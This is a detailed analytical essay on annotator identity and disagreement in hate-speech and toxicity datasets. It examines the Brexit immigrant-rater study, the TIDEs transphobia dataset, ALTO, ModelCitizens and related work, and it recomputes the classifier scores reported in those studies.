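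The researchers originally designed the index for crowdsourced data from anonymous raters. They try every possible division of the raters and keep the most polarized one. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) also groups raters by how far they agree. These methods can find camps among the raters, but they can't show that either camp consists of people the abuse targets.

### The "inclusive" classifier

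For each group, Akhtar and colleagues used the majority answer of its three raters as the gold label. They trained one BERT model on each group's labels and another on the combined labels of all six raters. The "inclusive" classifier needs no further training, because it flags a tweet whenever either group's classifier does.

They scored the classifiers on recall, precision and F1. Recall is the share of hateful tweets a classifier catches, and precision is the share of the tweets it flags that are hateful. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are. The published scores for hate speech average the results for hateful and harmless tweets, which obscures how the classifiers did on the rare hateful ones. The hits and false alarms in the last two columns are inferred from these averages. With a test set of 168 tweets, 18 of them hateful,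 they reproduce every published score.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 | Hateful tweets caught (of 18) | False alarms (of 150) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of all six | 0.658 | 0.742 | 0.684 | 11 | 19 |
| Control group | 0.573 | 0.518 | 0.514 | 1 | 3 |
| Immigrant group | 0.698 | 0.889 | 0.736 | 17 | 25 |
| Inclusive | 0.694 | 0.886 | 0.730 | 17 | 26 |

The immigrant group's classifier caught six more hateful tweets than the majority-vote classifier and raised six more false alarms. The control group's classifier caught almost no hateful tweets, probably because its raters had labeled so few as hateful that it had little to learn from.

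Adding the control group's classifier to the immigrant group's produced one more false alarm and caught no more hateful texts. The combining rule keeps every false alarm from either classifier, so it can't reduce their number, but it never catches fewer hateful texts than the better of the two. When the researchers applied the same rule to a set of sexist tweets, recall on the sexist ones rose from 0.711 with majority-vote labels to 0.939, while precision fell from 0.812 to 0.665.

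Akhtar and colleagues see the inclusive classifier as giving all perspectives an equal voice, but it lets any group get a text flagged without letting the others overrule it. That would be a serious problem for drag queens' banter, or for the sarcastic remark about terrorists that only the control raters in Google's study called toxic. Akhtar and colleagues also suggest using the targeted group's classifier alone, so choosing a rule partly means choosing who decides.

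The scores are uncertain because the test labels combined all six raters' votes, and a complete split between the groups is a tie. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023), which released the dataset for a research competition, labeled tied tweets at random. If complete splits were as common in the test set as in the whole dataset, there would be about nine among the 168 test tweets. If Akhtar and colleagues also broke ties at random, roughly half of those would count as harmless, and the immigrant group's classifier would be marked wrong when it agreed with the immigrant raters on them.

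The counts also suggest that the scores come from a single training run. Akhtar ran a similar experiment five times on a dataset with 100 racist tweets, about as many as the 106 hateful Brexit tweets. F1 on the racist tweets had a standard deviation of 0.08 to 0.10 across runs. On the hateful Brexit tweets, the immigrant group's classifier has an F1 of 0.57 and the majority-vote classifier 0.46, so the gap of 0.11 is not much larger than that standard deviation.

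### Migration or something else?

Each rater judged 1,120 tweets, which is plenty to learn how that person rates, but three immigrant raters are too few to show how immigrants in general rate. Three strict raters and three lenient ones could produce 62 one-sided splits whatever their backgrounds. Google's much larger pools differed less, and in both directions.

The two groups differed in more than migration. All the immigrant raters had a Muslim background, and many of the tweets attacked Islam, so religion may have mattered more than migration. The control raters had experience in labeling text, but Akhtar and colleagues mention none for the immigrant raters. Inexperience is a serious rival explanation because it could have made the immigrant raters stricter, as it may have done with Waseem's crowd workers.

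Education could matter too, since the control group were researchers and the target group included students. The study doesn't report the raters' ages or politics. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) points out that older adults can have different views on aging from crowd workers, who are mostly younger, but it is less obvious why age would produce such a large gap on tweets about Muslims and refugees. Politics could easily affect how someone reads a tweet from the week of the referendum. But European academics don't seem especially likely to be lenient toward anti-immigrant tweets, so politics is a weaker explanation than experience in labeling.

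There is a little direct evidence for the effect of background. Akhtar asked one of the immigrant raters about a tweet that mentioned "Muslim rapists". The rater called such words hateful and described regularly facing this kind of hate. This is one person's account, but it connects the rating to the rater's own experience. To separate the explanations, the study would have needed other groups, such as immigrants with labeling experience and Western students without it.

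One team in the competition improved its predictions for the Brexit tweets by using the raters' group membership. This doesn't settle the matter either, because with three members in each group, knowing a rater's group also narrows the rater's identity to three people.

### Predicting what the targeted group would say

Large projects have difficulty finding even three raters from every group that might be attacked. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) tried to predict how members of the targeted group would rate a text that few of them had rated.

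The ratings come from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. Five people rated each comment, and each person rated about 20 comments. The raters also reported their race, gender, politics and other traits, and answered questions about their online habits and their experience of toxic content.

The system has two parts. The first, a version of the language model GPT-2, predicts which groups a comment might harm, and a program then looks for raters who belong to those groups. The second, based on the language model RoBERTa, predicts how a given rater would score the comment, from 0 for "not at all offensive" to 4 for "very offensive". Its input is the comment and a short description of the rater, such as a white woman aged 55 to 64 who is politically independent and thinks religion is very important. Repeating this prediction for each member of the targeted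 group gives an estimate of the group's average rating and of how much its members disagree.

Fleisig and colleagues measured mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and actual values. They compared the system with a baseline that used only the text.

| Prediction for members of the targeted group | Text only | With rater information |
|---|---|---|
| One member's rating | 0.89 | 0.73 |
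| The members' average rating | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Variance among members | 1.69 | 1.22 |
| Ratings of comments that members found at least somewhat offensive | 0.96 | 0.80 |

The rater information clearly helped, but an error of 0.59 is still more than half a step on a five-point scale. The error was 0.41 for the average of everyone who rated a comment. So the system is less accurate for the people whose views it is meant to supply, probably because it has fewer of them to learn from.

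These figures also don't count errors in identifying the targeted group. The dataset doesn't record whom each comment targets, so Fleisig and colleagues relied on the groups that GPT-2 named. If it named the wrong group, they scored the system on how well it predicted the wrong people's ratings. On 100 comments that the researchers labeled by hand, GPT-2's answer was exactly right 58% of the time and at least partly right 81% of the time. The groups it named included racists, the educated and the non-violent. The researchers propose using the system to find comments on which the targeted group and the majority disagree, but they don't report how often it identifies such comments correctly.

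Their data allow a comparison of traits that the Brexit study couldn't make. When a model predicted individual ratings using only one trait of the rater, its error was 0.88 for race, 0.98 for age and 1.0 for education or political leaning. This mildly supports background over the other explanations, but a model given no traits also had an error of 0.88. Extra information shouldn't make predictions worse, so some of these differences probably come from the training process. The raters were also all in the United States, and the trait was race, not migration. The single item that gave the lowest error, 0.87, was whether the rater thought toxic posts were a problem.

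### Groups or individuals?

Later work on the same ratings casts doubt on how much group membership helps predict ratings. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) is named after the mistake of assuming that a group's average explains how each member behaves. The researchers added components for raters' social groups to a model that already learned each rater's habits separately, but this did not significantly improve its predictions.

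The result is compatible with that of Fleisig and colleagues. A rater's race or religion can be a useful clue when nothing else is known about them, but add little once a model has their past ratings. Figures in *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (Jaggi, Murali and colleagues, 2024) support this reading. Its best model had an error of 0.75 from the text alone, 0.71 with demographic traits added, and 0.66 with the rater's past ratings instead. With traits, past ratings and survey answers together, the error was 0.61, compared with 0.69 for Fleisig and colleagues' best version.

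Jaggi and colleagues also replaced the raters' real traits with guesses based on their survey answers and past ratings. Even the most accurate method guessed race correctly only 47% of the time and gender 63%. Yet in three of the four models they tested, using the guesses raised the error by only 0.01 or 0.02. In the best model, it rose from 0.61 to 0.66, so real traits may still contribute something. Jaggi and colleagues conclude that individual preferences may explain some disagreements better than demographic trends do.

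A language model could also stand in for the missing raters. In *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025) had Llama 2 relabel the Brexit tweets as six different people. The simulated raters agreed with each other far more than the real ones did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.58 to 0.81 compared with 0.35. The simulated Muslim migrant's labels resembled those of two control raters, not those of the immigrants. The instructions may have been part of the problem, since the task in a sample prompt was to judge whether a tweet expresses hate "towards Brexit", not toward immigrants. Current models are also far more capable than Llama 2 and might do better.

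Fleisig and colleagues warn against using predictions in place of real raters, because a model can make a group seem to have a single opinion. They suggest using predictions to find the comments for which a community's own ratings would be most useful. ModelCitizens, a later dataset, uses real ratings from members of eight targeted groups as its gold standard.

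## Small community teams that discuss and settle their labels

Vote counts show that raters disagree, but not why. Akhtar had to ask afterward to learn how one immigrant rater's own experience of hate had shaped a label. In a small team, raters can explain their answers to each other before they agree on a final label. Few projects work this way. Of the 135 hate speech datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed, disagreements were settled in meetings for eight, by bringing in extra raters for 27, and by discarding the disputed texts for nine.

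### Transphobia on four platforms

Lameiro, Dunagan and colleagues (2025), in *TIDEs*, used meetings to build a dataset for detecting transphobia, or hostility toward transgender people. The first author labeled all 3,479 posts, and one of four hired raters independently gave each post a second label. The hired raters were trans or nonbinary social media users, and the researchers met each one beforehand to check that they were familiar with transphobia online.

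The researchers chose four platforms to capture different kinds of hostility. They collected posts containing the word "transgender" from Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. They also collected Tumblr posts with tags popular among trans-exclusionary radical feminists, who see trans people as a threat to women. The other two sources were YouTube comments on videos by trans creators and Reddit posts from forums that ranged from friendly to openly hostile.

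| Platform | Posts | Final label "transphobic" | Raters disagreed at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Social | 990 | 86% | 10% |
| Tumblr | 873 | 53% | 29% |
| Reddit | 889 | 14% | 14% |
| YouTube | 727 | 19% | 9% |
| All | 3,479 | 45% | 16% |

The two raters shared an identity and a codebook but disagreed on 543 posts before they met. Lameiro and colleagues give no agreement score, but their counts can be used to estimate Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. If the first labels had about the same mix as the final ones, chance would produce disagreement on 49.5% of posts, so alpha would be 1 − 0.156/0.495, or 0.68. That is well above the Wikipedia project's 0.45, but much of the agreement comes from the easy contrast between platforms. On Tumblr or Reddit alone, the same calculation gives about 0.4.

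### A codebook that grew

Before hiring anyone, the researchers drafted a codebook with basic examples of transphobia, such as calling trans people mentally ill. They told the raters that the list was incomplete and asked them to use their own judgment and add to it. The final version has eight headings, including medicine, religion and news headlines. It doesn't mark which entries the raters added, but some are so specific that they probably came from posts the team had just read. One is the claim that the FBI threatened a nurse who had accused a children's hospital of illegal billing.

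The entries on coded language are the most useful for catching abuse that outsiders miss. "41%" is a joke about a statistic on suicide among trans people, and "TIM", short for "trans-identified male", is a derogatory term for a trans woman. Once a codebook lists such expressions, outsiders can look for them too. The team's knowledge may have mattered more for writing the codebook than for applying it. The researchers could have tested this by giving the finished codebook to other raters.

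Other entries involve political judgment. The codebook lists "concerns" about transition and positive reactions to anti-trans legislation as transphobic, a description many people who hold such views would reject. It is reasonable to collect labels that record transphobia as this team understands it, but this affects how much can be concluded from a classifier's score.

### Inside the consensus meetings

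The writer of one disputed comment didn't understand why people called someone a girl, because "he looks like a guy". One rater thought the writer was misgendering a trans woman, while the other thought the writer was defending a trans man. Lameiro and colleagues concede that nobody can tell which reading is right without context. The raters settled on "transphobic" because, on either reading, the writer was flippantly judging a trans person's gender by appearance.

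The team left the original disagreement unresolved and found a different reason for the label, one that didn't depend on knowing whom the comment was about. That is a sensible way to reach a decision, but the classifier is then trained on the same label it would get for an open insult. If the comment was a clumsy attempt at support, the classifier learns to flag similar attempts.

Discussion worked better on a post telling women that "males are biologically incapable" of empathy. The post doesn't mention trans people, and many women complain about men online without meaning trans people. But the raters recognized "males" and "biologically" as typical of writers who say "men" when they mean trans women. They labeled the post transphobic, adding that even if the writer did mean men, the claim assumed that biology determines a person's character, a belief they considered incompatible with trans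 identity.

For posts that needed extra discussion, the team also recorded a descriptive code, such as "anti-queer" (16 posts), "uninformed" (15) or "radical feminist" (11). Dataset users who don't regard such posts as transphobic could then treat them differently. However, the public file has only the final label for each post, not these codes or the two original votes.

The meetings also covered only posts the two raters disagreed on. If both made the same mistake, or both judged similar posts differently on different days, nothing prompted them to look again. In the public file, several posts reporting that a judge had blocked a federal rule on transgender students are labeled "not transphobic", while another headline about such a ruling is labeled "transphobic". That headline also mentioned harm to girls, which may explain the difference, but the file doesn't give the raters' reasons.

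### A classifier tested on its makers' labels

The researchers trained two classifiers on 80% of the posts and tested them on 10%, or about 348 posts. One was a logistic regression based only on which words a post contains, and the other was DeBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. The researchers compared both with Perspective's scores for toxicity and identity attacks.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
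|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, toxicity | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Perspective, identity attack | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| DeBERTa | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.81 |

The published figures contain two inconsistencies. The paper's text gives DeBERTa's recall as 0.75, which is a minor discrepancy, and Perspective's precision and recall are almost certainly swapped. The scores of the two trained classifiers imply that about 51% of the test posts were transphobic. With that share, a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.59 would give an accuracy of 0.76, not the reported 0.63. Swapping them gives 0.63, and the same correction works for identity attacks.

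The swap leaves F1 unchanged but reverses which type of error Perspective made more often. On the corrected figures, its toxicity score caught about 162 of 178 transphobic posts and wrongly flagged about 113 of the other 170. DeBERTa caught fewer, about 132, but wrongly flagged only about 16. Perspective flagged so many posts because the researchers used a very low threshold, 0.1, which gave it the best F1. Flagging every post would have given an F1 of 0.68, so Perspective's 0.72 was poor even at its best threshold.

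Perspective was also at a disadvantage because Jigsaw designed it to find rude comments, and a post supporting an anti-trans law can be polite. The team that wrote the codebook also labeled both the training and test posts, so a model trained on its labels had learned from thousands of examples of how the team applied its rules. Even the logistic regression beat Perspective. The result shows that a model can learn this team's judgment, but not that other trans people would share it.

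It also doesn't show how the raters' identity affected the labels, since no outside raters labeled the posts. Google's study had a control pool for this purpose. Two more small teams, one of trans raters and one of outsiders, could have labeled a few hundred of these posts with the same codebook. The first team would have shown how much the labels depended on these five people, and the second how much they depended on the raters being trans or nonbinary.

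Raters could not have fixed one problem, which came from the choice of posts. Przyłuska and Biesaga (2026), in *Employing Neo-Psychometric Natural Language Processing in Classification of Anti-Trans Social Media Posts*, found that "transgender" was more closely associated with the transphobic label than any other word. It was far more common in transphobic posts (895) than in the rest (152), largely because every Truth Social post had to contain it. DeBERTa seems to have learned this association, since it flagged the question "You are transgender, right?" and a post condemning the Nazis' persecution of transgender people. Classifiers trained on ordinary crowd labels make the same mistake with "gay".

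The classifier also did badly on unfamiliar platforms. When Lameiro and colleagues trained it on three platforms and tested it on the fourth, F1 fell to between 0.43 and 0.54. The Reddit scores are what a model would get by labeling every post transphobic if 27% of the test posts were transphobic, but the share of transphobic Reddit posts in the dataset is 14%, which is another inconsistency. The researchers say the system needs more work before anyone uses it to remove or hide posts.

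Even the 0.81 may be partly luck. Przyłuska and Biesaga trained their own classifiers on the public file, which has 3,509 posts instead of 3,479. Their best model, which measured how closely posts resembled items from psychological questionnaires on prejudice, scored 0.79 on one random split but averaged 0.76 over 100 splits. That drop is nearly as large as DeBERTa's lead over the logistic regression.

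### Women raters and an expert's ruling

For *ALTO*, researchers at the technology nonprofit Meedan also relied on a small community team but had an expert settle disputes. The corpus covers online gender-based abuse in Levantine Arabic, African French and Swahili. Civil society partners from Jordan, Kenya, Benin and Nigeria ran tip lines where people could forward abuse they had seen, and supplied keywords for finding more on X. The raters were all women, either members of these organizations or consultants they had hired. As in the transphobia project, they received pay and support for their wellbeing.

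The raters labeled 3,022 items, with two raters for each language. They decided whether an item concerned women or gender minorities, whether it was abusive and, if so, what kind of abuse it was. After the first rounds, a model selected the next items, favoring those with the least certain predictions. This saves labor, but it probably lowers agreement because raters see fewer easy cases.

The team met after each of the first two batches, mainly to improve the guidelines. One problem was how to label posts that insulted men with slurs for women. The team decided that such posts concerned gender but usually did not count as gender-based abuse, because they targeted men. They made an exception for slurs so extreme that they would probably distress women who read them. The raters then relabeled earlier items under the new rules.

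Disagreements about individual items went to the expert for that language, who worked closely with the lead researcher. This is faster than talking until two people agree, and one expert is likely to treat similar cases alike. But that expert's view then determines the label wherever the raters disagree. The experts were also researchers on the study, and in the transphobia project one of the two raters was always the first author. In both projects, then, a researcher took part in settling the disputes. (It is unclear who did this for French, because the description of the raters lists only two women for that language and no third person as the expert.)

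| | Levantine Arabic | African French | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items labeled | 954 | 1,026 | 1,042 |
| Alpha, whether the item concerns gender | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Alpha, main type of abuse or none | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Alpha, subtype of abuse | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Items used to test classifiers | 584 | 898 | 635 |
| F1, best existing model | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| F1, single-language model trained on the new labels | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

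Agreement was moderate, even among women from the same region who had trained on the same guidelines. Classifiers trained on their labels beat every existing model the researchers tried, including Perspective and a moderation model from OpenAI, mostly by catching more abuse. In Swahili, the classifier had a recall of 0.78 and a precision of 0.60. The OpenAI model that had the best F1 among the existing models had a recall of 0.39 and a precision of 0.76.

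These scores probably overstate the models' performance, because the researchers tested them only on items where the raters had agreed on at least the main type of abuse or the expert had decided the label. That excluded 905 of the 3,022 items, presumably including many of the hardest.

The researchers also tested the models on existing datasets labeled by other people, which partly addresses the concern about a team testing its models against its own labels. The single-language models scored 0.59 in Arabic, 0.43 in French and 0.20 in Swahili, all higher than the existing models, though the Swahili test contained only three abusive items. But the new models had also trained on other items from those datasets and the existing models had not, so the lead can't be credited to the new labels alone.

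The new models still flagged many harmless remarks about women. The Swahili model flagged 66% of them, compared with 19% for the OpenAI model. In Arabic, the figures were 23% and 12%. The new model did better only in French, where it flagged 45% compared with 54%. The researchers recruited no men or outsiders for comparison, so how much the raters' gender contributed to any of these results is unknown.

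### What discussion adds to a vote

Some disagreements between raters are mistakes. For *ToxiREX*, the raters reviewed their labels after seeing each other's choices, corrected their errors, and then tried to sort the remaining disagreements into errors and differences of perspective. This was so slow that they did it for only part of the data, and they often could not tell which kind a disagreement was. Still, a second look can remove accidental labels that a vote count would treat as dissenting opinions.

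Other raters notice the same words but set different thresholds for calling a post hateful. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a dataset in which raters highlighted the words that led to their label. On posts that divided raters between "hateful" and "offensive", 73% of the pairs who chose different labels had highlighted substantially overlapping words, meaning that the words both had marked made up at least 30% of the words either had marked. The dispute over the Brexit tweet was similar, since nobody could have missed that it called a refugee a "savage". Raters who talk can discover that they disagree only about the threshold. They then need a rule for where to set it, since more information about the post won't help.

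Discussion is most valuable when one person knows something the others don't. If only one of five raters recognizes a coded insult, that rater would lose a vote four to one, but in a meeting can explain the code, persuade the others and add it to the codebook for later posts. Discussion therefore largely removes the need for members of the targeted group to hold a majority, provided that at least one rater knows the code and the others listen.

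In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) put crowd workers into groups of three, each with one dissenter, to discuss whether texts were sarcastic or expressed a particular factual relation. The results support earlier findings that discussion can make answers more accurate. But neither task involved abuse, and the groups were not made up of people the texts targeted. Neither of the two community projects compared its settled labels with a simple vote, so it is unknown how much discussion improved them.

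### Dissent, independence and scale

The main drawback of a settled label is that it hides earlier disagreement. Fleisig and colleagues argue that texts on which members of the targeted group disagree may need especially careful handling, so a moderator would want to know which ones they are. In the transphobia dataset, the 543 disputed posts can't be told apart from the other 2,936. Lameiro and colleagues write that they value trans people's varying opinions over a falsely unified view, but a single yes-or-no label can't record those differences. The *ALTO* team is releasing its full set of annotations, including those it left out of its tests.

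Discussion also makes raters less independent. People may give way because a colleague is more confident, more senior or more willing to keep arguing. A rater who disagreed with the first author of the transphobia study was disagreeing with a project leader, and the paper doesn't report how often each side gave way. Discussion affects later posts too, because raters who have argued through many cases know what their partner will say about the next one. Higher agreement after meetings shows that the team has learned to work together, but it is poor evidence of what the wider community thinks.

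Discussing disputed labels also takes more labor as a dataset grows. The transphobia project collected about 7,000 individual labels, compared with 382,500 in Google's study. If Google's raters had disputed the same share of their 25,500 comments, they would have had nearly 4,000 to discuss, which would take about 200 hours at three minutes each. Scheduling those meetings might also have been hard, since 15 people rated each comment. Wang and colleagues conclude that small, hand-picked teams suit projects where everyone should apply one standard, while large crowds are better for recording a range of opinion.

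A project can get much of the benefit of discussion and still preserve disagreement. Schaekermann and colleagues had workers label each text alone, discuss it in writing under pseudonyms, and then reconsider privately, with "irresolvable" as a possible answer. They published both the original and the revised labels. The pseudonyms and private answers also made it harder for anyone to defer to a senior colleague, although a team of five who meet every week would struggle to stay anonymous.

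*On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) used a simpler method to label 1,954 audio clips in English and Spanish. For each language, three of the researchers independently labeled every clip. Each then reviewed the majority's answers alone and marked any they disputed. The group discussed only those clips and the ones on which all three had given different answers. They recorded "No consensus" if they still disagreed, and "Cannot say" if they agreed that the clip didn't contain enough information. "Cannot say" would have suited the comment about the person who "looks like a guy".

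These two labels were useful for testing classifiers. Bell and colleagues ran four toxicity detectors on the clips that people had been unable to decide on. Two detectors flagged none of the clips, while the other two labeled some of them toxic with high confidence.

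## ModelCitizens: raters from eight targeted groups compared with outsiders

In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. Unlike the small community teams, the raters included outsiders, who gave half the ratings for each post. Members of the group the post concerned gave the other half. Google's specialized pools, by contrast, had rated every comment, whichever group it was about.

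### Machine-written posts and invented threads

The posts come from ToxiGen, a dataset that *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes as 274,000 statements about 13 minority groups. The language model GPT-3 wrote them from prompts designed to elicit subtle, coded hate speech. Suvarna and colleagues began with about 8,900 statements that people had already checked, about 5,000 of which concerned their eight groups. They used GPT-4o to pick out the well-formed and informative ones, then kept 2,520, half toxic and half harmless by ToxiGen's own scores.

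GPT-4o also wrote two Reddit-style threads around each statement, one hostile and one harmless. In the harmless thread for "All asians love kung fu movies", someone asks whether the claim is true, and a reply praises kung fu films. In-group raters judged whether the threads were realistic, and 4,302 threads passed. These threads and the bare statements make up the dataset's 6,822 posts, so most statements appear three times.

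The researchers chose the eight groups partly because Prolific, a website that recruits paid study participants, had enough members of each. Native Americans and disabled people appear in ToxiGen but not in ModelCitizens.

### One question for both sides

Suvarna and colleagues recruited 828 raters, all living in the United States and fluent in English. They classified raters as in-group or out-group based on their answers to Prolific's screening questions. Three in-group and three out-group raters rated every post, for a total of about 41,000 ratings, or about 49 per person.

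ModelCitizens used attention checks but, unlike Google's study, did not test what raters understood by toxicity. This allowed a wider range of views but probably also let in more careless raters, since people qualified even if earlier clients had rejected up to half their work.

The out-group differed from post to post. A gay man was an in-group rater for posts about LGBTQ+ people and could be an outsider for posts about Muslims. Google's control pool excluded both of the groups Google studied, whereas many of the outsiders in ModelCitizens may belong to a group that online abuse targets.

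Raters scored how toxic, offensive or harmful each comment was to the targeted group, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a score above 3 as toxic because that cutoff gave the highest agreement among raters. Unlike in-group raters, who could consult their own reactions, outsiders had to imagine how someone in the group would react. They might give a high score to be safe when unsure, or a low one because they didn't notice anything wrong.

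### Missed and amplified harm

In-group and out-group raters disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Suvarna and colleagues call it "missed harm" when only the in-group raters label a post toxic, and "amplified harm" when only the out-group raters do. Both names are accurate only if the in-group is right. The table gives the percentage of posts in each category.

| Posts about | Missed, no thread | Amplified, no thread | Missed, with thread | Amplified, with thread |
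|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian people | 19.6 | 5.4 | 8.2 | 9.8 |
| Black people | 6.1 | 28.3 | 17.1 | 13.3 |
| Jewish people | 8.7 | 16.5 | 13.7 | 16.1 |
| Latino people | 15.2 | 14.2 | 18.7 | 10.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 13.4 | 21.7 | 10.5 | 29.6 |
| Mexican people | 8.9 | 10.1 | 14.0 | 14.6 |
| Muslim people | 9.3 | 12.3 | 21.2 | 9.9 |
| Women | 4.0 | 13.1 | 10.6 | 15.9 |
| Average | 10.7 | 15.2 | 14.3 | 14.9 |

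When raters saw only the statement, outsiders amplified harm more often than they missed it. The difference was largest for posts about Black people, where amplified harm was more than four times as common as missed harm. Outsiders also rated more harshly in Waseem's study and on most of the comments on which Google's control and African American pools disagreed, but in the Brexit study the immigrants were harsher.

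Posts about Asian people showed the opposite pattern. Outsiders missed harm in 19.6% of them and amplified it in 5.4%. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that Americans have become especially alert to insults against some groups, such as LGBTQ+ and Jewish people, and so overestimate the harm. By the same reasoning, they may be less alert to insults against Asian people. Prejudice could also contribute. *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) cites evidence that people with negative beliefs about a group are less likely to label speech against it as hateful. The ModelCitizens study did not measure raters' attitudes, so it can't test either explanation.

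### What the threads changed

Adding a thread nearly removed the overall tendency to amplify harm: outsiders amplified it in 14.9% of posts and missed it in 14.3%. Excluding posts about LGBTQ+ people, the averages were 12.8% amplified and 14.8% missed across the other seven groups. The evidence that outsiders see too much harm therefore comes mainly from statements shown alone and from posts about LGBTQ+ people.

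For some groups the direction reversed. Outsiders missed harm in 21.2% of the posts about Muslims that had a thread, more than twice the rate for those without one. For posts about Black people, missed harm rose from 6.1% to 17.1%, while amplified harm fell by more than half. For posts about Asian people, missed harm fell to 8.2% and amplified harm rose slightly.

Suvarna and colleagues also found that the threads changed more labels from harmless to toxic than from toxic to harmless for posts about Muslims, Black people and women. For the other five groups, more labels changed from toxic to harmless. A hostile thread may give in-group raters a reason to read an ambiguous sentence as an attack, while outsiders still judge the sentence alone. Separate disagreement rates for hostile and harmless threads would help test this, but the researchers don't give them.

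A moderator usually sees a comment in its thread, so the results with threads are closer to real moderation. But GPT-4o wrote the threads from instructions, which for the hostile ones specified a "hostile, conspiratorial, or discriminatory discussion". The stance of a real thread is often less clear.

### Panels of three

Chance affects the majority even more in panels of three than in Google's panels of five. Suppose 80% of the people in a group would call a post toxic. Two panels of three drawn from that group would have opposite majorities 19% of the time. If 60% would call it toxic, the majorities would differ 46% of the time.

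Krippendorff's alpha for the ratings averaged 0.36, ranging from 0.30 for posts about LGBTQ+ people to 0.47 for posts about women. Suvarna and colleagues call this level of agreement moderate and comparable to earlier work on toxic language. They don't say whether the figures cover only the in-group raters or all six people who rated each post.

By a rough estimate, two panels of three raters from the same group would disagree on about 23% of posts at an alpha of 0.36, 26% at the lowest alpha, and 18% at the highest. This assumes that 40% of individual ratings are "toxic", about the share of posts labeled toxic in the dataset, and that support for the label varies smoothly from post to post (following a beta distribution). The observed 27.5% disagreement between insiders and outsiders isn't far above the 23% estimate, so much of it may have nothing to do with group membership.

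Luck can't easily explain a consistent direction, though. If the two sides differed only by chance, missed and amplified harm would be about equally common. That is true for Mexican people, with or without a thread, and the researchers found only weak differences between the two sides' ratings for the Latino and Mexican groups. For bare statements about Black people, however, the split is 28.3% against 6.1%, a very large imbalance across roughly 315 posts. Because each person rated dozens of posts, a few unusually strict or lenient raters could produce some of it, but they would have to be very unusual to produce all of it.

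### Two classifiers

Suvarna and colleagues trained two open language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Google's Gemma 3 (12 billion), on the new labels to produce the classifiers LlamaCitizen and GemmaCitizen. They used 6,153 posts for training and 669 for testing, and treated the in-group label as correct in both sets. The table compares the classifiers with systems available in 2025.

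| System | Accuracy (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 58.6 | 20.6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 63.6 | 32.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B before the new training | 64.3 | 64.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 68.7 | 56.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69.2 | 69.6 |
| o4-mini | 69.7 | 71.2 |
| GemmaCitizen | 74.7 | 71.2 |
| LlamaCitizen | 75.2 | 71.8 |

About 60% of the posts are harmless, so a program that flagged nothing would be right about 60% of the time. Perspective did slightly worse than that. Its F1 score implies it caught about 36 of the roughly 268 toxic posts, which is unsurprising for posts meant to be subtle. The researchers also set its threshold at 0.7, and a lower threshold would have caught more.

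LlamaCitizen beat OpenAI's o4-mini, the best of the existing systems, by 5.5 points in accuracy but only 0.6 in F1. Assuming 40% of the test posts were toxic, o4-mini caught about 251 of the 268 toxic posts and wrongly flagged about 186 of the 401 harmless ones, while LlamaCitizen caught about 211 and wrongly flagged about 109. Training on in-group labels therefore produced a classifier that flags fewer posts than o4-mini, which suits a website more worried about silencing people than about missing abuse.

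The results for individual groups come from small samples. LlamaCitizen's accuracy ranged from 67.6% on posts about Latino people to 85.0% on posts about women. Gemini scored higher than LlamaCitizen on posts about Latino people, and o4-mini did on posts about Black people, but the percentages imply leads of one post and two posts, respectively.

On posts with threads, LlamaCitizen scored 74.5%, and the best existing systems scored 65.2%. LlamaCitizen had an advantage because it had trained on thousands of threads that GPT-4o wrote from the same instructions as the test threads. Some test statements may also have appeared in its training data, in different threads. Suvarna and colleagues ensured that no post was in both the training and test sets, but they don't mention keeping all three versions of a statement in the same set.

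### In-group, merged and out-group labels

Suvarna and colleagues trained Llama on the same posts with in-group labels, out-group labels, and merged labels decided by a majority vote of both groups. Because only the labels changed, this experiment is more informative than a comparison with existing systems. Beating those systems doesn't show that in-group raters are better, since any training on posts of this kind would probably help.

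| Labels used for training | Accuracy (%) | Correct out of 669 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 430 |
| Out-group | 72.3 | 484 |
| Merged | 74.9 | 501 |
| In-group | 75.2 | 503 |

The in-group labels scored two posts higher than the merged labels, which is no real difference, and 19 posts higher than the out-group labels. The out-group labels still raised the score by 54 posts, about three quarters of the gain from the in-group labels.

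The gap of 19 posts could also be luck. It would fail the usual test of statistical significance if there were more than about 94 posts, or 14% of the test set, that only one of the two models got right. The researchers don't report how many such posts there were, and they give one accuracy figure for each set of labels, with no range from repeated training runs.

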